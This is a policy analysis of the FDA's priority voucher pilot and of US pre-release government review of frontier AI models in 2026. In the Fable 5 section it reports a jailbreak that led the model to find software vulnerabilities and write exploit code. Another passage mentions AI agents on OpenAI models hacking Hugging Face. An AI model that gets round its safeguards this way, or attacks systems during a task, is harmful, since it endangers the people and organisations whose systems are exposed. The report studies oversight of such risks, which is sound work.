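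The president sometimes set the priority himself. On 18 April 2026 Donald Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to psychedelic drugs that met the programme's criteria and already had "breakthrough" status, which the agency grants on early evidence of a substantial improvement. Six days later the FDA announced three awards to companies developing psychedelic drugs. At least one recipient, Compass Pathways, had substantial evidence. It had tested its psilocybin treatment for depression in two large late-stage trials and an earlier one, with more than 1,000 participants in all, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*. The order shows political influence over which drugs were reviewed first, but not that the drug was a poor choice.

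### How fast and how careful

The FDA justifies the faster review by pointing to how it is organised. Makary, a cancer surgeon, compared the new process to a "tumor board", where specialists from several fields discuss a patient and reach a decision together. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, companies submit parts of the application early and talk to the agency more often. The usual review teams make independent recommendations, then discuss them with a council of senior officials. The relevant FDA centre still makes the decision, under the same legal standards for safety and effectiveness.

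Some of this could save time without reducing care. But the promised review time of one to two months starts only after the company has filed a complete application. Staff who read parts of it earlier may spend far more than two months on it in total, so comparing the promised time with a six-month review overstates the time saved.

The FDA approved the first voucher drug on 9 December 2025, in a decision meant to strengthen domestic production of antibiotics. The approval came at most 54 days after the voucher was awarded, since the first vouchers dated from 16 October. The fourth approval, in March 2026, was for a higher dose of the existing drug semaglutide. The fifth, on 1 April, was the first for a new molecular entity, an active ingredient the agency had never approved before. By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 voucher drugs. Its programme page lists the dates of awards and approvals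 but not the length of each review, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate how often the agency met its promised review time.

Former officials and outside experts objected to the pace. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard medical professor, told the Associated Press that a review in one to two months had no scientific precedent and that the FDA lacked the resources to do it in the usual detail (Newsday carried the story). Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Richard Pazdur, who briefly directed the FDA's drug centre in 2025, said the programme should aim for efficiency instead of speed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026).

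Reuters reported that officials had delayed two of the reviews, partly over safety concerns that included the death of a patient who was taking one of the drugs. The death does not establish that the drug was dangerous. The delays are evidence that the one-to-two-month target was too short for some drugs and that reviewers could take longer when they had doubts. It is too early to judge the safety of the 12 approved drugs.

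In January 2026, Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) reported concern about possible court challenges to the programme and growing scrutiny from Congress. Congress had written the tradable vouchers into law, whereas Makary created the new ones as a pilot. A company that missed out could argue that the FDA had favoured a rival without a good explanation. The agency could answer that its review goals are not legally binding, so it can finish any review early. That is a fairly strong defence of speed alone, but it would not justify an approval in which political appointees had overruled reviewers without a scientific reason.

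### Status in late 2026

Makary left the FDA in May 2026, and the agency awarded no vouchers in the next six months. In November, Reuters reported, citing internal documents and six anonymous sources, that the agency had shelved the programme. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, companies could still apply for vouchers, but their applications did not advance and the council that oversaw the reviews was inactive. The FDA replied that the pilot was "ongoing" and that career staff were still working to meet its commitments on the drugs already chosen. Both accounts could be largely true if the agency is finishing old reviews without taking on new ones.

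The FDA's next leader may decide whether to revive the pilot. At the end of November, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner, according to BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*. She was Makary's principal deputy when the pilot began, but that alone is weak evidence that she would revive it.

### Limiting favouritism

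Published criteria help only if they exclude some applicants. The FDA published its five priorities, but a company could fit almost any promising drug under "large unmet medical needs" or "affordability". A stricter rule might admit only drugs for serious diseases with no approved treatment, and cap the number of places each year. An unsuccessful applicant could then point to a specific mistake in the decision. A strict rule could exclude a drug needed in an unexpected emergency, so the agency would need to be able to make exceptions and explain each one publicly.

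The agency should also give its reasons for each selection and publish some information about the applicants it turned down. Ten of the 22 winning drugs, or 45 per cent, came from companies with White House pricing deals. That share would be unremarkable if those companies submitted about 45 per cent of equally strong applications, but the FDA would need to explain it if they submitted only 15 per cent. Companies may want to keep unsuccessful applications secret, so the agency could publish totals without naming applicants.

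Representative Jake Auchincloss complained that the voucher programme was "shrouded in secrecy" and that the FDA had not answered several inquiries, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reports that industry groups also wanted more openness. Secrecy is a risk for companies because they might lose a voucher to a better-connected rival.

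Separating the people who choose the drugs from the people who review them is probably the most important safeguard. CSPI found in the FDA's staff manual that senior leaders, many of whom reported directly to the commissioner, took part in both voucher selection and approval discussions. Someone who has publicly backed a drug has a reason to want it approved, as FDA officials did after their long collaboration on Aduhelm. Reviewers could still advise on whether the evidence was ready for a quick review, because officials might otherwise pick weak drugs. Once a drug is chosen, reviewers should be able to return it to the normal timetable without asking the people who chose it.

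The FDA may already have tried something close to this. Reuters reported that the council of political appointees had not vetted the two most recent voucher approvals, a pancreatic cancer drug and a cholesterol pill. If the FDA published how long those two reviews took and how long other drugs waited in the meantime, outsiders could begin to judge whether the council had made reviews faster.

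## How AI companies shaped the US pre-release review

Research on how AI companies influence American policy is young and relies heavily on the impressions of insiders. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and 13 named advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten named the industry's influence over academic research, and nine named its control of the information that reaches officials. Seven named the industry's high status, and seven named its influence over the media. The experts worried most about weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some policy goals at the expense of others.

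These counts show which suspicions were common in a small group, but they don't measure how often any channel changed a decision. Tran and colleagues have since partly tested one suspicion by looking for information capture in public comments, and they found little sign of it.

OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Election spending is far larger. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 and raised $125 million by the end of that year. It supports candidates who prefer a light national framework to separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. AI money therefore supports both sides of the debate, and these sums don't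 show whether it influenced any particular rule.

The companies had also asked for different things. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* summarises the proposals several of them sent the government in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan. Anthropic thought developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical risks to national security. Google preferred voluntary evaluations and a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models.

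### From 90 days to 30

In April 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic let only selected partners use it, and the White House began to consider reviewing such models before release. That spring officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, an early draft of which would have made the reviews mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By early May officials were discussing a working group that would include technology executives, according to a New York Times report relayed by Fortune (2026). The leading developers were therefore involved in the discussions before the order's text was public.

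By the third week of May, the review had become voluntary. The leaked draft order, which Gizmodo printed in full in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have given the government access to the most capable models for up to 90 days. Technology companies wanted 14 days, according to press reports that the news agency AFP summarised in The Standard. President Donald Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

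Most accounts say the main role was played by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March and still advised the president. Officials had believed he supported the order. The night before the signing, he began to warn that voluntary review might one day become mandatory, and he reportedly called Trump the next morning to argue that the order would slow innovation and help China. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that he and Trump spoke the night before, and also mentions a more mundane explanation, that the heads of the big AI companies could not attend the ceremony.

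Sacks also argued on his podcast that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. He accepted that the worries about Mythos were legitimate. His argument fairly described how Anthropic had handled Mythos, but it is weaker against a general rule, since the next developer to build such a model might be less careful.

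The roles of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are disputed. Semafor reported that they and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order, partly by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The Washington Post also described last-minute calls from all three. Musk called the claim false and wrote that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. The sources are anonymous and the denials come from interested parties, so outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right without the call records.

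Other companies wanted the order. A source told Semafor that OpenAI supported it, and Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary vetting. The government was also divided, into three camps according to a Politico account relayed in LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. Sacks's camp favoured innovation, one led by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, preferred a voluntary first look. Outside the government, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders urged Trump to sign the order and called for stronger oversight.

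Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that shortened the window from 90 days to "up to 30 days". A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter window and a voluntary framework, while others pushed for a mandatory one. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the language that rules out mandatory licensing.

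The leaked draft already contained the voluntary framework and the clause against licensing, word for word. Apart from small edits to names and titles, the only real change in the final version is that the government gets a shorter period of access. Sacks may well have won that change after 21 May, but he must have won any concessions on licensing or voluntary participation earlier. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* called the final version "significantly pared-back", but the access period was the only substantial cut from the leaked draft.

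The earlier change from mandatory to voluntary review probably mattered more, because a company that can refuse a review has little reason to worry about how long it takes. But the evidence for that change is weaker, since the mandatory draft is known mainly from second-hand reports.

Sacks called the 30-day limit "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying a release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic called it an important step, and Google also welcomed it, according to Fortune.

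### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design the review. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following arrangement:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting others, which models count as "covered frontier models".
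2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building falls in that category.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are therefore counted back from the release to trusted partners, although many news reports said they were counted back from public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 December. The government's access would begin no earlier than 2 August and end on 1 September. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, they would begin on 1 November, and officials could examine a version that the developer had corrected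 after two months of use by the partners.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days of access would comply. The order has no default rule for missed deadlines, because officials don't decide whether a model can be released. If they are still testing on the thirtieth day, the developer can release the model, as it could have without any review. In practice this resembles permission by default, but the FDA can stop a drug trial with a clinical hold, and the order gives officials no equivalent power.

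The order also disclaims any authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits how officials may read the order's section on frontier models. It does not bind Congress, and another section preserves agencies' powers under existing laws. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for a time in the month Trump signed the order. A developer might reasonably question how voluntary its cooperation was.

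Sacks wrote that the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for each new version of an existing model. The order's text contains no such limit and leaves the threshold to the NSA's director, who could set it higher or lower than Sacks expected. But the tests cover only cyber capabilities, so the order would not apply to a model with dangerous biology capabilities if it was poor at hacking.

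### A framework few people have read

Officials completed the framework by 1 August and discussed it with technology companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not plan to publish it. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, together with "a variety of smaller companies", according to Forlini's sources. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that smaller and open-source developers were generally excluded from the conversations. These accounts may be compatible, because only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself, according to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Some of the smaller companies may therefore have come to Washington without seeing the framework.

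According to Nolan's account of press reports and sources, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a risk to national security, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, and employees would have limited access to them. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, so the limits would hinder a company that uses its unreleased models for its own work. Several groups of officials would run the review instead of a single office.

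Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. Their makers could benefit from having fewer obstacles to a release, but could lose customers who came to prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved". The exclusion also weakens security, because it leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most. It would be an odd way for the largest American developers to protect themselves, since they took on a review that their open-weight rivals avoid.

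Critics from across the political spectrum objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to run the oversight in public. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which led the letter with that group, objected to the secrecy but not to the idea of testing, and in June it had welcomed the order for trying to avoid mandatory licensing.

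A White House spokesperson replied that the government would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on them, and an attacker could learn what the government cannot yet detect. Those reasons hardly apply to the definition of a covered model or the timetable, and a small developer needs that information to know whether to apply.

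The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August. On 1 September it sued four federal bodies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks later the government released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn little more from the pages than the names of two officials who had taken part. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government, but officials still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

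On 30 October the White House withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages), on grounds that included national security and commercial confidentiality. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) found no court ruling on those grounds as of 6 November.

The government did have to supply an index of the records it was withholding. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI labs identifying the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The first is from 25 June, so the clearances began more than a month before the framework was complete. The government says it is withholding the messages because the partners came from confidential customer lists. If those were the labs' own lists, as seems likely, a hospital or small bank that was not already a customer may have had little chance of early access, however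 badly it needed to find its own weaknesses.

### The September Accord

The next arrangement relied on the companies to check themselves. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now requires in government documents instead of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control, which cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking.

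The Accord had no dates at first. Officials and the companies agreed some on 3 December, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

| Commitment | Date set in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment | A plan by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
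| An independent external auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | The companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

These dates are useful because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they measure activity more than safety. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. It also does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). By default the company chooses its auditors, much as Boeing picked the employees who certified its aircraft.

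The signatories accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If that happens, the practices the companies adopt in the meantime are likely to become the first draft of the rules. This would give the companies the same kind of early influence that the Confederation of Indian Industry sought with its White Paper.

### What evaluators may publish

An external audit informs the public only if the auditor can publish what it finds. In September Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people with knowledge of the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in private on 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October Anthropic's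 position towards some evaluators appeared to have softened.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Reuters saw a contract that could bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

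The companies have real secrets to protect, because an evaluator who works inside one lab and then moves to another could carry valuable methods to a rival. They have discussed having employees observe the visiting teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. But the details of how a developer trained or contained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of how dangerous the model is. In those cases, whoever decides what to redact also decides how much the public learns about the danger.

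Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, jointly investigated how agents running on OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI first offered them two days on site, then extended this to six days over three trips after the researchers noticed gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. The researchers also edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided. They also acknowledged that they had drafted and redacted the report partly with a view to the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A company can therefore soften a report without censoring it if the evaluators want companies to keep inviting outsiders in.

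Evaluators also depend on developers in other ways. METR does not take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator belongs to Accenture, a consulting firm that also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate an OpenAI model in five business days but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

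More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. Evaluators could bargain for these terms more easily together than one at a time, because a company that dislikes one evaluator's terms can now hire another.

### Whether the industry captured the review

Carpenter and Moss's test begins with the public interest, which critics and defenders of the order have mostly left vague. One possible measure is AEF-1's evaluation period of twenty business days, or 28 calendar days. A full 30-day window would cover that and leave two days to act on the results, but the 14 days that companies reportedly wanted would be too short. A longer window has an unusual drawback under this order, because the partners who receive the model next are supposed to use it to find and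 repair their own weaknesses. A 90-day review could keep it from them two months longer than a 30-day one. To meet the first part of the test, a critic would have to show that the extra testing would benefit the public more than the earlier repairs.

There is good evidence that policy moved towards the industry, because both texts are public and the window shrank by two-thirds in 12 days. Nobody has yet made the comparison needed to tell whether policy also moved away from the public interest. The change from mandatory to voluntary review would be a stronger example, but critics would need the text of the mandatory draft to support it.

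The third part is deliberate and effective action by the industry. There is fair evidence that Sacks obtained the shorter window, but it is not obvious that he counts as the industry. He was a technology investor, but he also advised a president who disliked regulation and who, according to Axios, was not keen on the earlier version. If Sacks was mainly carrying out the president's wishes, the case looks more like the pro-industry politics that Carrigan found behind the Minerals Management Service. The evidence against the companies themselves is weaker. They reportedly asked for 14 days and got 30, and two of the leading developers had supported the 90-day draft.

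Capture must also be consistent or repeated. The private briefings, the Accord and the talks over publication all gave large developers more influence than anyone else had. The developers pressed for that influence themselves in the talks, at least at first. The government decided to keep the framework secret, and it is hard to tell how much the companies wanted that. The review also gave the government some power over the companies. Senator Mark Warner and the Cato Institute's Juan Londoño both warned that officials could use the review to pressure companies they disliked, which would be closer to McChesney's rent extraction than to capture.

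The evidence so far meets only part of the test. There was a shift towards the industry and some deliberate lobbying for it, but no one has shown harm to the public or established how much of the shift the companies caused. One of the withheld records, a draft order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing, could help answer the last question. It would show whether the window had already shrunk by then or whether the companies had nine more days to argue for a shorter one.

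## Pre-release review of AI models in practice

Officials began influencing who could use particular models while the White House was still arguing over the order. They first relied on voluntary testing and private requests, then turned to export controls in June 2026.

### Testing agreements

The oldest arrangement is voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with it in August 2024, and the centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers often supply a model with its safeguards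 reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure its full abilities.

These agreements gave the government information but no veto. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, noted that month in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the tests had so far carried no consequences, though officials could use the results to try to stop a release.

### The refusal to widen access to Mythos

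Anthropic has released several models called Mythos, and some accounts confuse them. Claude Mythos Preview was the model that alarmed officials in April. Mythos 5 followed in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 later in the autumn.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations find and fix weaknesses in their own software. About 50 organisations had access by the end of the month, including the National Security Agency. Anthropic then proposed adding roughly 70 more. The White House objected, the Wall Street Journal reported on 29 April. Officials worried about security and believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is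 not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had any legal right to refuse, but Anthropic complied. The refusal did not last, and in early June the company extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. That was about twice the expansion officials had opposed five weeks earlier, and it is not clear what had changed.

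### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

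Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control directive barring every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq. The account describes the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a frontier model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

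The letter did not explain the national security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. With it, they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the withdrawal denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but other researchers could check it if they had the Amazon report.

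The government relented in stages:

| Date | Event | Days since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Officials let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 14 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models | 18 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 | 19 |

The first step covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to DW. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a "significant" amount of computing power.

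The dispute also gave the industry a new opportunity to influence policy. Governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify action, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. These criteria are sensible, but if officials adopt the resulting standard, the companies will have written the first draft of the test for when their own products come off the market.

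### The gated release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had more warning. It previewed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June. He discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology then asked the company to stagger the release.

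The limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states more mildly that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need consent for each customer, and it publicly objected to making this process "the long-term default".

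CAISI ran more tests, with OpenAI's technical experts available in Washington. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given a "green light", and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the "green light" description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

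This is defensible as a statement of law for GPT-5.6, because officials had made a request that OpenAI could in theory have refused. It does not fit Fable 5, which Anthropic could not legally offer to foreigners until the Commerce Department acted. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI also made its decision two weeks after the government took a rival's best models off the market, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

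### Control over early access

In July CNBC reported that the government had also taken over decisions about which organisations could use new models first. Anthropic had previously chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen the members of a similar programme called Daybreak. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, both lists now needed government approval. Quartz (2026) describes a new central body, Gold Eagle, that would approve partners. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

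CNBC relied on anonymous sources, but its report fits the events of June, when the government had a say in the labs' choice of partners. The government had approved the companies in the GPT-5.6 preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and on 26 June it cleared a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again.

De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations had early access by August, and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. She also cites a report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

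### Releases from September onwards

| Model | Release | Known government involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to selected US organisations | US bodies had access before release; the UK institute did not |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days | The US government and the UK institute both tested it first |
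| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | The White House reportedly asked for US testing before any UK testing |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | By late November, to vetted organisations | None disclosed |

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical", its highest level, for cyber risk. The company had already slowed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so the government's review was not the only cause of delay. Altman called the review productive and said participation was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*).

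ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the request about British testing came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But the UK institute had tested Astra before its release, so the policy may only have required the British to wait their turn, or officials may not have applied it consistently.

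Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life scientists to apply for access through the company's own verification programmes and mentions no government clearance, which is weak evidence that there was none. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that a company took part. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long reviews usually take or whether one developer waits longer than another.

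### Informal licensing

Critics on the left and right have described these events as licensing without a licensing law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this is worse than a formal agency. A formal agency has to link its decisions to specific risks and give reasons that an applicant can challenge, and the law that created it limits its powers. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private over evidence it had mostly heard by word of mouth, and the public learned of the alleged jailbreak from the press. The argument carries extra weight because Cato dislikes agencies such as the FDA, which it considers too slow and too open to capture for a fast-moving technology.

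Two of Cato's claims go too far. Cato argues from the Fable episode that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic took part in government testing before the launch and still lost its models, so the episode is better evidence that cooperation offers no protection. Cato also calls the process "essentially undisputable". Anthropic chose not to go to court, but Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the directive after losing access.

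There is strong evidence that officials control releases, but weaker evidence that they favour well-connected developers. The lawyer Neil Chilson warned in the spring that informal restrictions benefit insiders, and a start-up could not expect the kind of access Altman has had through his meetings at the White House. Yet officials held back models from the two companies that had the most contact with them, and both companies asked for clearer rules. Amazon, whose report set off the June directive, sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it was not simply a rival using the regulator.

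Favouritism may matter more in the choice of customers. A bank that receives Mythos months before its competitors can repair its systems first, and perhaps learn to use the model for other work. De Mooy calls the selection of these organisations "industrial policy without accountability". As with the FDA's priority vouchers, a researcher would need a list of rejected applicants to find out whether influence decides who gets access.

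### Political control

A government that uses approval to bend companies to its wishes does the reverse of what capture theory describes. Anthropic is the obvious example. In the winter it refused to let the military use its models without conditions, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. By mid-June, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one department had judged the company too dangerous for the government to use, and another had judged its models too dangerous for foreigners to use. OpenAI, which signed a contract with the Pentagon, had a month of discussions, compared with 90 minutes for Anthropic.

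In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress warns that officials could go further, for example by giving one political party's organisation early access before an election and denying it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened. It also concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

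Several facts count against the idea that the government was campaigning to punish Anthropic. In April the White House sought wider government access to Mythos, and both sides said its meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went well (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026)). During the June shutdown, David Sacks wrote that officials wanted Fable back on general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). The comparison with OpenAI is also imperfect. Officials could negotiate over GPT-5.6 before its release, but Fable was already in public use when they learned of the jailbreak, so they could only interrupt it.

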